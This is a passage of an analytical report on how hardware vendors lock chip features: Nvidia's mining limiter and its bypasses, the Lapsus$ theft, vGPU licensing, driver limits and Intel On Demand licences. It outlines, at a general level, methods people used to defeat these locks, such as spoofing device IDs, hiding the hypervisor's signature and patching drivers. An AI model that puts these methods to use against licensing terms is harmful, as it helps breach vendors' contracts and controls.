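Nvidia could not extend the repair to the RTX 3060 cards it had shipped between late February and mid-May. Their firmware accepted 470.05, and changing it would have required each owner to install an update. Gamers might have done so without noticing, but miners had good reason to refuse and little to lose, because new drivers mostly bring improvements for games.

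Nvidia also could not disable the leaked driver. Smith pointed out that it had no expiry date, so miners on Windows could use it indefinitely, and that Nvidia could not stop people from sharing copies. The limiter did not require permission from a server either, so Nvidia could not disable the driver by withholding permission. An expiry date would have helped in March 2021, but it would also have forced every gamer to replace a working driver periodically or lose the use of the card.

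Two kinds of RTX 3060 therefore circulated after mid-May, and buyers could not tell them apart from the box. Nvidia told Smith that the revised cards would not get a new label because their official specifications had not changed. It used the LHR label only for models that had first been sold at full speed.

On the original cards, the limit lasted less than three weeks on a desktop PC running Windows, and no later driver could restore it against the owner's wishes. The share of all RTX 3060 cards affected is unknown. The original cards were sold for about 11 weeks, and Nvidia went on making the model for much longer.

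### The theft of February 2022

On 23 February 2022 Nvidia discovered that intruders had broken into its network. In a statement that appears in The Daily Swig's *Nvidia hackers allegedly attempting to blackmail company into open-sourcing GPU drivers* (2022), the company confirmed that they had taken employees' credentials and some proprietary information and had begun leaking it. A group called Lapsus$ claimed responsibility, as it had for earlier attacks on Brazil's health ministry and the Portuguese media company Impresa.

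Lapsus$ said it had a terabyte of data, including driver and firmware material, private tools and "everything about Falcon", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hackers Threaten to Release Mining-Limiter Killer*. Falcon is a small controller inside Nvidia's graphics chips that handles security among other jobs. The site's sources, who had seen the first leaked files, said the files matched the group's claims.

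Lapsus$ demanded that Nvidia issue an update removing the mining limiter, and threatened to publish hardware files if Nvidia refused. Sims reported in *Nvidia attackers threaten to leak mining-limiter bypass algorithm* that the group also threatened to publish the limiter's algorithm. Within days it also demanded that Nvidia make its drivers open source permanently. Brett Callow, an analyst at the security firm Emsisoft, told The Daily Swig that he could not think of another incident with such odd non-cash demands. He guessed that the hackers were miners and gamers themselves.

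Lapsus$ also offered to sell a bypass for LHRv2 cards, at first for $10 and later for $1 million, according to SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Hacked*. Tom's Hardware doubted that even a large mining company would pay (*Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass*, 2022). Free programs already recovered part of the lost speed, and Ethereum was expected to end mining later that year.

It is unclear whether Lapsus$ had a bypass to sell. SemiAnalysis states that the group used the stolen source code to build a driver without the limiter, but reports no test of it. PC Gamer's *Hacker group threatens to release bypass of Nvidia's hash rate limiter* (2022) found no confirmation that the bypass existed, and Sophos' *Ransomware with a difference* suggested that we may never know. Tom's Hardware also had doubts because the group demanded that Nvidia remove the limiter, which would have made the bypass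 worthless.

If the handshake worked as Nvidia described, the card should have rejected any driver that the thieves compiled from the source code, because it would not have had Nvidia's signature. To get around this, they would have needed Nvidia's private signing key or a flaw in the check, which the source code might have helped them find. Arghire, of the trade publication SecurityWeek, reports that the thieves apparently got two expired certificates that Nvidia had used to sign code. The researcher Bill Demirkapi found that Windows still accepted them for drivers. But the Windows check is meant to protect the computer from malicious drivers, and the graphics card might still have rejected a driver that passed it.

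Of the secrets at risk, the signing key was worth far more than the detection algorithm. Anyone who held the key could have signed a driver without the limiter, and every card of the affected models would have run it. Miners could already work out by trial and error what triggered the detection algorithm, though reading its code would have saved them time.

### Whether the theft led to the full bypass

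NiceHash announced its full bypass on 7 May 2022, about ten weeks after the theft. The makers of NBMiner released one for Linux at almost the same time. TweakTown's *NVIDIA LHR crypto mining gimp has been unlocked, for Linux at least* calls the timing suspicious and raises the possibility that the two teams were in contact or that Nvidia had helped them, but it offers no evidence for either idea.

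The timing may have an innocent explanation. NBMiner's developers had been working on bypassing the limiter since at least the previous August, and makers of rival mining programs had good reason to study one another's releases and respond quickly. The stolen files could have helped one or both teams, but no public evidence shows that they did. NiceHash did not disclose its method, as Club386 reported, so outsiders could not compare it with the leaked material.

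Lapsus$ itself apparently never published a bypass, and PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* suggested in May that arrests had stopped the group before it could. In August 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had committed offences against Nvidia and other companies, according to Bloomberg Law's *Teenagers Convicted of Uber and Nvidia Lapsus$ UK Hacks* (2023). SC Media's *Teen Lapsus$ hackers found guilty of high-profile cyberattacks* notes that police had arrested both in January 2022, the month before the Nvidia theft.

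### Nvidia removes the limiter

Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, in a change known as the Merge. On 12 October Nvidia released driver 522.25, which no longer contained the limiter. Nvidia's announcement, *GeForce RTX 4090 Game Ready Driver* (Burnes, 2022), covers a new graphics card and faster games but does not mention the limiter's removal. The release notes left it out too, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022).

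A Reddit user noticed that the limiter was gone when an RTX 3080 Ti began mining at 112 to 113 MH/s without a bypass. KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* reports that Linux driver 520.56.06 had also dropped the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed the change by mining Ethereum Classic, an offshoot of Ethereum that still used a nearly identical algorithm. The site's RTX 3080 Ti mined at 75 MH/s on an older driver and over 103 MH/s on the new one.

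Nvidia gave no reason for the removal. TechPowerUp called it a last-ditch effort to clear unsold RTX 30 cards. PC Gamer replied to similar suggestions that hardly any miners were left to buy them, and its figures support this. Ethereum Classic was trading at about $24, against $1,328 for Ethereum, and at that month's energy prices a card drawing 300 watts would have needed some 600 MH/s to come close to breaking even, nearly six times the RTX 3080 Ti's hash rate.

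The removal also supports Smith's account of how the limiter worked. Owners only had to install a new driver, and whatever fuses and firmware checks Nvidia had added in 2021 did not prevent that driver from lifting the limit. The revised cards were therefore protected only against older drivers that lacked the limiter. If Nvidia had repeated its March 2021 mistake in a later driver, that driver could have unlocked those cards too.

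### Timeline

The table assigns each setback to one of three causes. In a detection failure, the card ran the limiter but a mining program evaded it. In a release-control failure, Nvidia issued signed software that lacked the limiter. In a secrecy failure, outsiders obtained confidential material.

| Date | Event | Failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | RTX 3060 goes on sale | None | Ethereum mining at about half speed |
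| March 2021 | Nvidia releases driver 470.05 | Release control | Full speed on a primary card with a display, under Windows |
| Mid-May 2021 | Revised RTX 3060 requires driver 466.27 or newer | None (repair) | New cards refuse 470.05; older ones still accept it |
| August 2021 | NBMiner update | Detection | Up to about 70% of full speed |
| October 2021 | T-Rex mines two currencies at once | Detection | Nearly all of the card's capacity earns money |
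| 23 February 2022 | Nvidia discovers the Lapsus$ theft | Secrecy | Leaked files, but no confirmed bypass |
| 7 May 2022 | NiceHash announces its full bypass | Detection, probably; method undisclosed | Full speed on nearly all limited cards except LHRv3 |
| Late May 2022 | NiceHash extends its bypass to LHRv3 | Detection, probably; method undisclosed | About 90% of full speed on those cards |
| 15 September 2022 | Ethereum stops using mining | None | The limiter loses its purpose |
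| 12 October 2022 | Nvidia releases driver 522.25 | None (withdrawal) | Full speed on any limited card with the new driver |

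## Checks in the host computer's software: GPU virtualization licences

Nvidia backed its mining limiter with signatures and fuses, but it enforces several other limits mainly through drivers on the customer's computer. One of these limits protects vGPU, its licensed software for sharing one graphics chip among several virtual machines.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs many of them on one server, so a company can keep its employees' PCs in a server room and let people connect from anywhere. Giving each of those PCs graphics hardware is harder. In what Nvidia's user guide calls pass-through, the hypervisor assigns a whole graphics card to one virtual machine, so the others cannot use it. With vGPU, a manager program on the host shares the card among virtual machines, and a driver inside each one uses its share as if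 it were a separate card.

Employers are the main buyers of vGPU licences. Nvidia's licensing guide describes one licence for streaming ordinary applications, one for office desktops and one for using professional graphics programs remotely. Nvidia also licenses vGPU for AI and other computing. It lists data-centre and workstation cards for vGPU, such as the L4, the A40 and the RTX 6000 Ada, but no GeForce cards.

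Nvidia therefore restricts vGPU in two ways. The host driver checks that the card is an approved model, and sharing does not work on other cards, so this check is a feature lock. Each virtual machine must then obtain a licence from a licence server. Customers must buy these licences separately from the card, and having them does not enable sharing on a GeForce card.

### What happens without a licence

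A virtual machine normally borrows a licence over the network when it starts and returns it when it shuts down. If it cannot get one, it still starts at full performance. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for version 14 of the software, after 20 minutes without a licence the driver caps the display at 15 frames per second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on graphics chips. After 24 hours, the cap drops to 3 frames per second and CUDA stops working.

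The current rules for AI and other computing are stricter. According to Nvidia's *Licensing*, an unlicensed virtual machine drops to an idle level of computing performance after 20 minutes. One that had a licence and then lost contact with the licence server keeps its full performance for seven days by default. These grace periods protect paying customers, because a broken network connection could otherwise stop a whole office from working. But they also let an unlicensed machine run for 20 minutes after every start before its performance drops.

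Nvidia was more lenient at first. According to its *GRID Licensing Guide* for an early version, virtual machines ran at full capability without a licence, and Windows users saw only a warning.

Nvidia still relies on the contract alone for some uses. A customer who runs ordinary office applications on a whole card, either in a single virtual machine or on a server without a hypervisor, needs a licence, but no software checks for it. In these cases, Nvidia's status command reports the product as licensed even if the customer hasn't obtained a licence from the licence server.

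The software only partly checks other uses. Under the version 14 rules, if 50 people used applications through one virtual machine, the customer owed 50 licences, but the software checked for one, so only the contract enforced the other 49. A virtual machine doing computing on four whole cards needed four licences, but the software also checked for just one. Nvidia presumably tolerates these gaps because most of these customers are businesses that expect to honour a contract.

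### The 2021 bypass

In spring 2021, enthusiasts published code that bypassed the model check on consumer cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Virtualization Unlocked On Gaming GPUs via Hack* reported that the code could save some users the thousands of dollars an approved card costs.

The host driver used the card's device ID, a number that identifies the card's model, to decide whether to allow sharing. The published code gave the driver the ID of an approved card instead. Lilly, in *How To Unlock NVIDIA Virtualization On GeForce GPUs*, described the lack of vGPU on consumer cards as "entirely software based". Sharing worked once the driver accepted the false ID, because the consumer cards used the same silicon as approved ones. The Tesla P40, an approved data-centre card, uses the GP102 chip, which Nvidia also put in GeForce cards.

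This bypass was reusable because the same code worked for every owner of an affected model. However, it needed a Linux host running the KVM hypervisor and did not work on Windows or with VMware's hypervisor. In Tom's Hardware's view, these limits ruled it out for most users.

The code addressed the model check, not the licences, though the driver that imposes the licence penalties also runs on the customer's server.

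### Why newer cards resisted it

The bypass worked on most cards of the Maxwell, Pascal and Turing generations but failed on the next generation, Ampere, according to a table in the user-written *vGPU_Unlock Wiki*. Earlier reports by Tom's Hardware and Lilly included GA102, the Ampere chip in the RTX 3080 and 3090, among the chips it unlocked. The wiki is more credible on this point because it draws on users' experience, whereas the news reports repeated a list published with the code. The code could easily have contained an entry for GA102 before anyone had got sharing to work on it.

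The likely cause is that, since Ampere, vGPU has relied on SR-IOV, a standard that lets one physical device appear to the computer as several. Proxmox, which makes software for running virtual machines on servers, tells users to enable SR-IOV for vGPU but notes that cards from before Ampere may not need it. In March 2021, TechPowerUp reported that GeForce cards still lacked SR-IOV support. A false device ID can make the driver start sharing an RTX 3090, but the driver then needs the card to appear as several virtual devices, and changing the ID does not make it do so.

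How Nvidia withholds SR-IOV from GeForce cards is unclear. The lock could be in fuses, in signed firmware or in both. In the 2025 forum thread *SR-IOV on NVIDIA 40x0 or 50x0?*, one participant recalled that Nvidia had physically fused it off in the chip, but was not certain. In *vGPU for consumer hardware*, a thread on Nvidia's own forum, a user asked whether GeForce hardware was incapable of SR-IOV, but the reply discussed only licensing and support.

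Cards from the older generations stayed open to the bypass, as the first RTX 3060 cards did to the leaked driver. But owners of these older cards depend on ageing software. According to Nvidia's support table, release branch 16 is the last to support Pascal data-centre cards, and its maintenance ends in July 2026. Owners of unlocked Pascal cards can keep running that branch after that, but without fixes for new faults or security holes.

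### Three other limits in the driver

Nvidia officially blocked GeForce cards from running inside virtual machines for nearly seven years, but users could bypass the block within a few weeks. On 2 June 2014, Williamson (2014), in *[PATCH] kvm*, told the developers of QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines with KVM, that Nvidia's driver 337.88 stopped with an error when it detected KVM. KVM normally identifies itself to the software it runs. The driver worked if that identification was missing or different, so Williamson supplied an option to hide it. Proxmox adopted the change on 24 July, according to Maurer (2014), in *[PATCH] disable kvm cpu signature if x-vga is enabled*.

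Nvidia lifted the refusal in March 2021 with driver 465.89. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Enables Beta Support For Virtualization On GeForce GPUs* noted that GeForce chips had always been capable of virtualization and that users already had ways to enable it. Nvidia gave up little revenue by allowing this, because a GeForce card could still serve only one virtual machine at a time, and customers who wanted to share a card among several still had to buy a professional model.

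The cap on video encoding is a workload restriction in the strict sense. Graphics chips contain a dedicated circuit for compressing video, and each recording or live stream occupies one encoding session. Nvidia's driver limits the number of simultaneous sessions on GeForce cards but not on most professional cards, even when both use the same chip. Counting sessions is far easier than recognising mining, and it doesn't slow legitimate programs by mistake.

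Owners were altering the driver to remove this cap, probably by 2021. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Lifts Some Video Encoding Limitations from Consumer GPUs* called the method relatively simple, though a reader commented that owners had to remove the cap again after each driver update.

Nvidia itself has raised the cap repeatedly, usually without announcing it. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Silently Increases GeForce NVENC Concurrent Sessions Limit to 3* (2020) reported a rise from two sessions to three in June 2020. Nvidia allowed five in 2023 and 12 by December 2025. vMix, which makes live-video software, found nothing about the change to 12 in the release notes, then ran 12 encodes at once on an RTX 5070, according to its post *NVIDIA GeForce GPUs now support up to 12 NVENC hardware encodes*.

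Nvidia did not explain these increases. Some users credited the people who had been removing the cap, while a commenter on the Tom's Hardware article credited Intel's cheaper cards, which had no cap. Competition seems the better explanation, because the bypass had existed for years and was useful only to people willing to alter a driver, whereas any buyer could choose an Intel card.

A company running a streaming service will still notice the cap, but someone recording a game at home rarely will. According to the *NVENC Application Note*, Nvidia applies the limit of 12 to all the GeForce cards in a computer combined, so a server with four of them gets 12 sessions, not 48. In McAfee's terms, Nvidia has reduced the damage for buyers who would not have paid for a professional card anyway and kept it for those who might.

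The last of the three limits affects people who use several cards together. A program that splits work among cards has to pass data between them, which is fastest when one card can access another's memory directly. Otherwise the data has to go through the computer's main memory.

When the RTX 4090 came out in late 2022, its driver offered direct transfer, but the function was broken. The workstation builder Puget Systems measured 54 gigabytes per second between two cards with direct transfer and 31 without it. But in a separate test, the receiving card held zeros instead of the copied data, and several AI training programs crashed or hung. In the developer-forum thread *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, an Nvidia representative replied that the 4090 did not support direct transfer and that future drivers would report this.

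Nvidia kept that promise with driver 525.105.17, which Puget Systems tested on 13 April 2023. The driver removed direct transfer, transfers ran at about 31 gigabytes per second, and training on two cards worked. Nvidia could fairly describe this as correcting a false report, but the 4090's hardware was capable of direct transfer. It worked on the RTX 6000 Ada, a professional card with the same chip, and an altered driver later made it work on the 4090 too.

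The altered driver came from Tiny Corp., a start-up that builds AI computers. *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), a critique of US export controls on chips, dates the driver's release to June 2024, but a user in the Nvidia forum thread had switched to it by the end of April. Nvidia's limit had therefore held for about a year. *Whack-a-Chip* adds that Chinese data centres reportedly use RTX 3090 and 4090 cards for AI, and that such drivers could make them more effective.

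Nvidia has since made this kind of alteration easier. Its Linux documentation states that Blackwell-generation cards, which include the RTX 5090, work only with its open kernel modules. These modules are the part of the driver that runs with the operating system's full privileges. Nvidia publishes their source code, so anyone can edit a limit in that code and compile the result. In the 2026 thread *Dual RTX 5090 TP=2*, a user reports restoring direct transfer this way.

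The benefit of restoring direct transfer varies widely. That user measured a 2.7% gain when running a language model on two RTX 5090 cards, in a single test run. *Patching NVIDIA's driver and vLLM to enable P2P on consumer GPUs* (McLeod, 2026) reports 15% to 50% more output from two RTX 3090 cards, but McLeod also modified the program that ran the model. Direct transfer should matter more as the number of cards grows. One forum user without it found that adding a third RTX 4090 to two others barely improved performance.

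| Limit on GeForce cards | In force | First known bypass | What the bypass changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing through vGPU | Still in force | Spring 2021 | The card ID the driver read | Works up to the Turing generation, not on Ampere |
| No use in virtual machines | By June 2014 to March 2021 | June 2014 | The hypervisor's announcement of itself | Nvidia dropped the limit |
| Cap on video encodes | Still in force | By about 2021 | The driver | Nvidia raised the cap from 2 to 12 |
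| No direct transfer (RTX 4090) | Since April 2023 | By April 2024 | The driver | Altered drivers also work on the RTX 5090 |

### Why the owner of the host wins

The owner of a computer can defeat a check that runs on it by changing either the information the check uses or the check itself. The vGPU bypass supplied a false card ID, and the virtual-machine bypass withheld the name of the hypervisor. Both left Nvidia's check in the driver unchanged. Owners bypassed the encoding cap and the limit on direct transfer by editing the check.

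Requiring a signature on the driver would have prevented that editing, but users could still have bypassed the ban on virtual machines, because Williamson's method worked with Nvidia's unmodified driver. A driver's checks are especially easy to bypass inside a virtual machine, because the hypervisor supplies all the information the driver can get about the computer, including the processor's description, the list of devices and the time of day.

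Nvidia could make a card's identity much harder to fake by giving each card a secret key and having the driver request a signature made with it, as the H100 already allows for remote attestation. A GeForce card could then no longer pass for a Tesla by reporting a different ID number. But an owner able to alter the driver could still remove that check from it.

The decision to allow a function therefore has to be made somewhere the owner cannot edit, or the function has to depend on something the owner cannot supply. The move to SR-IOV apparently created such a dependence, since the host's software could not substitute for virtual devices that the card did not present. Some Intel server processors go further and check signed licences bound to the individual chip.

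### Firms that will not alter a driver

These weaknesses matter little to a firm that needs Nvidia's support and refuses to run altered drivers. An engineering company that wants to give 50 designers remote workstations, for example, needs design software that works on the cards, updates that install without trouble, and someone to call when the system fails. According to Notebookcheck, makers of professional software have validated the approved cards for this kind of use. The reply in *vGPU for consumer hardware* described vGPU as a product with software and support that take effort to maintain, not just a function that Nvidia switches on.

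A bypass gives the company the function without any of that. Its staff would have to check that sharing still worked after each update, and they could hardly ask Nvidia to investigate a fault on a card that was misreporting its model. The company could also face legal trouble. A simple block in the driver is enough to deter a customer like this, and a contract term probably would be too.

The forum thread on the RTX 4090 shows businesses reasoning this way. After Nvidia disabled direct transfer, one user asked whether the change was permanent and whether companies training AI models would have to buy professional cards, explaining that they needed to make "the right business decision". That user wanted an answer from Nvidia before spending money, rather than a way around the driver. Another user later reported using Tiny Corp.'s version of the driver.

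Some serious projects do without professional cards, however. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with about 2 billion parameters at Tsinghua University on RTX 5090 cards, which they chose for low cost per unit of computation. They started with 24 cards and finished with 96, some provided by an investment firm. The whole run took under 18 days and cost less than $6,900 at rental prices. A research group that can adapt its own training software to consumer cards needs Nvidia's support less than an engineering company does.

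These customers differ more in how much they depend on the vendor than in their size or the strength of the check. Nvidia can therefore keep selling vGPU despite a public bypass for some cards. It was still updating its licensing documentation in November 2026, for release 21 of the software. The number of people who share unapproved cards is unknown, but Nvidia loses little money when enthusiasts who would never have bought a professional card unlock a cheap one.

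## Signed licences for paid features: Intel Upgrade Service and Intel On Demand

Intel has twice sold processors with functions that stayed off until the customer paid again. The Intel Upgrade Service of 2010 let PC owners speed up a cheap desktop processor by buying a code, and Intel On Demand, launched in 2023, let data centres switch on extra circuits in their server processors. Both were feature locks, since neither depended on the processor's workload. On Demand avoids the main weakness of Nvidia's driver checks because the processor itself checks the licence.

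### The $50 upgrade card

The Upgrade Service began with the Pentium G6951, a dual-core desktop processor that ran at 2.8 GHz. Intel had disabled 1 of the chip's 4 megabytes of cache (fast on-chip memory), as well as Hyper-Threading, which lets each core handle two streams of instructions at once. The upgrade enabled both. TechPowerUp reported that the processor cost $99 and the upgrade $50.

The buyer scratched a card to reveal a code and typed it into a program from Intel's website. Intel's activation server verified the code, and the extra functions worked after a restart. According to WikiChip's *Upgrade Service*, the upgrade was tied to the motherboard, not the processor, and was probably stored there with the start-up firmware. An owner who replaced the motherboard therefore lost the upgrade.

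Intel described the service as a pilot, and *Intel trials downloadable CPU upgrades* (The Register, 2010) reported that it covered the US, Canada, the Netherlands and Spain. The reaction was hostile. *Intel wants to charge $50 to unlock stuff* (Hollister, 2010) compared the service to video games that charge for content already on the disc. *Intel to Pilot Chip Upgrade Program* (Burt, 2010) quoted at length the writer Cory Doctorow, who objected that the service turned owners into mere licensees. Intel's spokesman replied that it saved people from buying a new system. The Register, however, took Intel's side, arguing that a customer who gets the performance the box promised loses nothing if the chip could do more.

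The price was harder to defend. According to a review cited by WikiChip, a Core i3 with both functions cost only about $15 more than the Pentium. In 2011 Intel extended the service to more processors, including the Pentium G622. In *Intel to Offer CPU Upgrades via Software for Selected Models*, Vättö (2011) calculated that if the upgrade still cost $50, a G622 buyer would pay 77% more for at most 23% more performance. Vättö thought the upgrade could make sense for owners of ready-built PCs, who often cannot choose or replace the processor.

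CRN's *Intel Adds Core i3, Pentium Processors To Upgrade Service Program* reports that Intel called the pilot's reception "generally positive" and said the pilot cost almost nothing to run. But one of the two PC builders CRN interviewed could not imagine presenting the upgrade to a customer as a benefit. Intel soon dropped the service, in 2013 according to WikiChip and in 2011 according to other accounts.

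No public bypass of the Upgrade Service is known, but one would have saved only $50 for someone who already owned the PC and about $15 for someone still choosing a processor. The service also covered only a few cheap models, mostly in ready-built computers whose owners were unlikely to tinker with them.

### How an On Demand licence reaches the processor

Intel's second attempt was for its Xeon server processors. It published the first supporting code for Linux in 2021 under the name Software Defined Silicon, and renamed the programme Intel On Demand in 2022. According to HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023), Intel had already tried the idea with some customers on the two previous generations of Xeon.

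The driver's description by Box (2022), in *Intel Software Defined Silicon*, and the instructions that the server maker Lenovo gives its customers show how a one-time activation works:

1. The customer orders a feature and receives an authorization code by e-mail.
2. The customer reads the processor's identification number, which Intel calls the PPIN, and enters it on Lenovo's website with the code and the server's model and serial number. The website generates an activation key. Lenovo's *Enabling Intel On Demand Features* makes the PPIN mandatory for this step.
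3. The server passes the processor an authentication key certificate. This contains a key that the processor keeps in its own non-volatile memory, which retains its contents without power.
4. The server passes the processor a capability activation payload, which is the licence for a particular feature. The processor checks it with the stored key. If the licence is genuine, the processor stores it and updates its configuration.
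5. The customer turns the server off and on again, and the feature becomes available.
6. The server can then read a state certificate from the processor, which lists the licences it holds. Lenovo asks customers to upload a status report.

The activation key that the customer downloads in step 2 presumably contains both the certificate and the payload. Box does not explain how the processor verifies the certificate. It probably uses a key that Intel built into the chip, because otherwise owners could install their own key and sign their own licences.

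The driver only carries messages in this process. Intel published the driver's source code, so anyone can change and recompile it. The driver returns an error if the processor reports that On Demand is not enabled. An owner could easily remove that check, but the processor would still reject a licence that Intel had not issued.

Each licence works on only one processor. Lenovo's *Enable Intel On Demand* shows a dual-processor server reporting a different PPIN for each processor. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Finalizes 'Intel on Demand' Pay-As-You-Go Mechanism for CPUs* notes that activation applies to a single socket (the connector that holds one processor), not the whole machine or data centre. A company with 500 dual-processor servers would need 1,000 activations to enable a feature on all of them. The licence is stored on the processor, so it should move with the processor to another server,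 unlike the 2010 upgrade.

Because of this binding, a leaked On Demand licence should unlock only the processor it was made for, which already has the feature. If a single code unlocked every chip, one customer could have posted it online and ended the restriction. When the news site LWN covered the scheme in February 2022, a reader asked in *Thoughts on software-defined silicon* whether every chip would have the same key, and predicted that the key would leak. Another reader guessed that Intel would instead sign an identifier belonging to each processor, and Lenovo's instructions suggest that this guess was right.

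Attackers could build a reusable bypass if they stole the private key that Intel uses to sign licences or found a flaw in the part of the processor that checks them. Intel could also enable one by accident, as Nvidia did with driver 470.05, for instance by releasing an internal test licence that every processor accepts, if such a licence exists. Opening a processor and altering its stored configuration would unlock only that processor and would risk destroying an expensive chip.

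The processor stores a one-time licence permanently, so it does not need ongoing contact with Intel, and On Demand has no grace periods like vGPU's for an owner to exploit. This also leaves Intel with less control after the sale. The driver has commands to add licences and read records, but no separate command to remove a licence.

### Paying by use

Intel also offered On Demand by metered use, which it called the consumption model. Its programme page listed Lenovo, HPE and phoenixNAP as providers. HPE offered metered use through its GreenLake cloud service, and phoenixNAP rents out physical servers by the hour or month, so the customer running the software often did not own the processor.

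The processor records how much its enabled features have been used. In November 2022, *platform/x86/intel/sdsi* (Box, 2022) added support to the Linux driver for reading this record, called a "meter certificate". The processor returns the certificate when the driver requests it, and the certificate contains a counter for each group of features. The provider can compare two readings to work out how much to bill.

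Suppose the counter for a group of features reads 40,000 units at the start of a month and 52,000 at the end, so the provider would bill for 12,000. If the processor signs the certificate, as the name suggests, a customer who wanted to report only 2,000 could not change the number undetected. The customer could still refuse to send the certificate or claim that the server had failed.

The meter therefore needs someone who can respond to a missing reading. A company that rents out servers can read the meters itself and cut off a customer who doesn't pay. If the customer owns the server, the seller has to rely on a contract. The meter that Box describes measures use without limiting it, whereas the licences proposed for AI chips would also have to stop the feature at a set amount of use.

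### What Intel sold

On Demand covered the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors (Sapphire Rapids and Emerald Rapids). Most of the features were accelerators, circuits that take over one kind of task from the processor's general-purpose cores. Intel grouped them into packages. Fischer's *Intel On Demand* lists an additional package for data analysis on the fourth generation.

| Feature | What it does | Package |
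|---|---|---|
| Software Guard Extensions | Protects code and data in isolated areas of memory | Security Upgrade |
| QuickAssist Technology | Speeds up compression and encryption | Communications and Storage Suite |
| Dynamic Load Balancer | Distributes work among the cores | Communications and Storage Suite |
| Data Streaming Accelerator | Speeds up moving data in memory | Communications and Storage Suite; Analytics Suite on some models |
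| In-Memory Analytics Accelerator | Speeds up database work | Analytics Suite |
| Virtual RAID on CPU | Combines several drives for speed or protection against failure | Sold separately, fifth generation only |

Intel did not lock Advanced Matrix Extensions, which speed up the arithmetic in AI programs, although Tom's Hardware had expected that it might. The features it did lock are useful mainly to companies whose software can use them, such as a web-hosting firm that might pay for QuickAssist because it encrypts a lot of traffic.

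Intel published no prices at launch. HPCwire asked how much customers would pay and got no answer. Intel's programme page referred customers to server makers and sales representatives. Without prices, nobody outside these companies can calculate how much a bypass would have saved.

Customers could also get the features by paying more at the outset for a fully enabled processor, according to Killian in *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*, or by buying from AMD. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *Intel Preps Software Defined Xeon CPUs* quoted an earlier article from the site about AMD selling server processors with unrestricted features. These alternatives limited what Intel could charge and what a bypass would be worth.

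Other readers of the same article argued over whether customers were paying twice. One complained that every buyer would pay for working circuits that were then locked, since disabling a circuit does not make the chip cheaper to produce. Another answered that Intel had always disabled parts of its cheaper processors, and that the only change was that buyers could now pay to enable them. The second reader is right if Intel would otherwise have disabled the same circuits permanently, but if Intel would have left them on, On Demand removed features that buyers would otherwise have received. QuickAssist fits the second reader's account better because, according to Fischer, Intel had previously included it only in certain processors.

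### The end of On Demand

Intel archived its public code repository for On Demand on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot. The files remain readable, but Intel no longer updates them. The news site Phoronix noticed the archiving some time later. By then Intel had also removed most of the programme's documents from its website, though Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reported that some old PDFs were still available. Killian notes that the newer Xeon 6 processors do not support On Demand.

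Intel argued that the programme would let customers buy a cheaper server at first and pay for features when they needed them, which would turn a large purchase into a running cost. Lisa Spelman, then in charge of Intel's Xeon business, told HPCwire that even cars had become "an on-demand type of offering". Intel apparently gave no reason for ending the programme.

The explanations for On Demand's failure come from the press. Killian thought Intel had probably dropped it because it was unpopular. According to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Data Streaming Accelerator*, it made little sense for the largest cloud companies to pay extra for features in chips they had already bought. TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go hardware upgrades* repeats this explanation and adds that smaller companies worried about long-term costs and complexity. TechSpot suggested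 that Intel was now more interested in making money from AI accelerators.

These reports are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because TechRadar credits TechPowerUp, which credits Phoronix. None of them gives sales figures or quotes a cloud company that turned On Demand down. Low demand is still the most likely explanation for On Demand's absence from Intel's next processors, since Intel would have had little reason to drop a profitable scheme. A bypass is much less likely, since none of the reports mentions one.

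Ending the programme did not unlock the processors already sold. A new driver could remove the limit on Nvidia's cards, but an On Demand feature stays off until the processor receives a licence. If Intel and its partners stop selling licences, owners of locked processors will be unable to enable the feature unless Intel gives licences away.

### Was the lock strong, or did nobody try to break it?

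No bypass of On Demand appears to be publicly known. Killian's article ended with the hope that someone would find a "jailbreak" for these processors, which suggests that Killian had not heard of one. This is weak evidence, since a data centre that had bypassed the lock would have had good reason to keep it secret.

The lock appears to have held from the launch in January 2023 until at least November 2025, or 34 months, more than twice as long as Nvidia's limiter lasted before its full bypass. This suggests that Intel's design was stronger only if people were also trying hard to break On Demand. Miners began attacking Nvidia's limiter as soon as it appeared, and every increase in hash rate earned them money.

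The more serious attempts a lock has survived, the better the evidence that it is strong. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of breaking a weak lock and a 1% chance of breaking a strong one. After 20 independent attempts, the weak lock would have a 12% chance of being unbroken and the strong one an 82% chance. Survival would be good evidence of strength, because it is nearly seven times as likely with the strong lock. After one attempt, the chances would be 90% and 99%, so survival would be almost no evidence. With no attempts, it would be no evidence at all, because both locks would certainly be unbroken.

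The design seems strong because the processor checks the licence itself, each licence works on only one chip, and the owner can't get around the check with an older driver or a false device ID. But the implementation could still be flawed, and Intel's description of the design does not show how well it built the checks.

The evidence for low demand is stronger. The press accounts agree that few customers wanted On Demand, and its features were of no use to most hobbyists, who do much of the unpaid work of breaking locks. Data-centre companies had more to gain, but they depended on Intel for support, just as the vGPU customers who will not run altered drivers depend on their vendor. By contrast, owners of Intel desktop processors did look for ways to keep AVX-512, an instruction set that Intel had removed.

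The record shows that a large manufacturer can build individually licensed features into mass-produced processors and let outside companies handle activation, but it is not evidence that such a lock would withstand people with a strong motive to unlock the features.

Sales figures are one kind of evidence that could help settle the question, because they would show how much customers were willing to pay and therefore how much a bypass was worth. The lock would look strong if thousands of companies had bought licences at several hundred dollars each and still nobody had found a bypass, but if Intel had sold only a few hundred licences, the lock's survival would be weak evidence of its strength.

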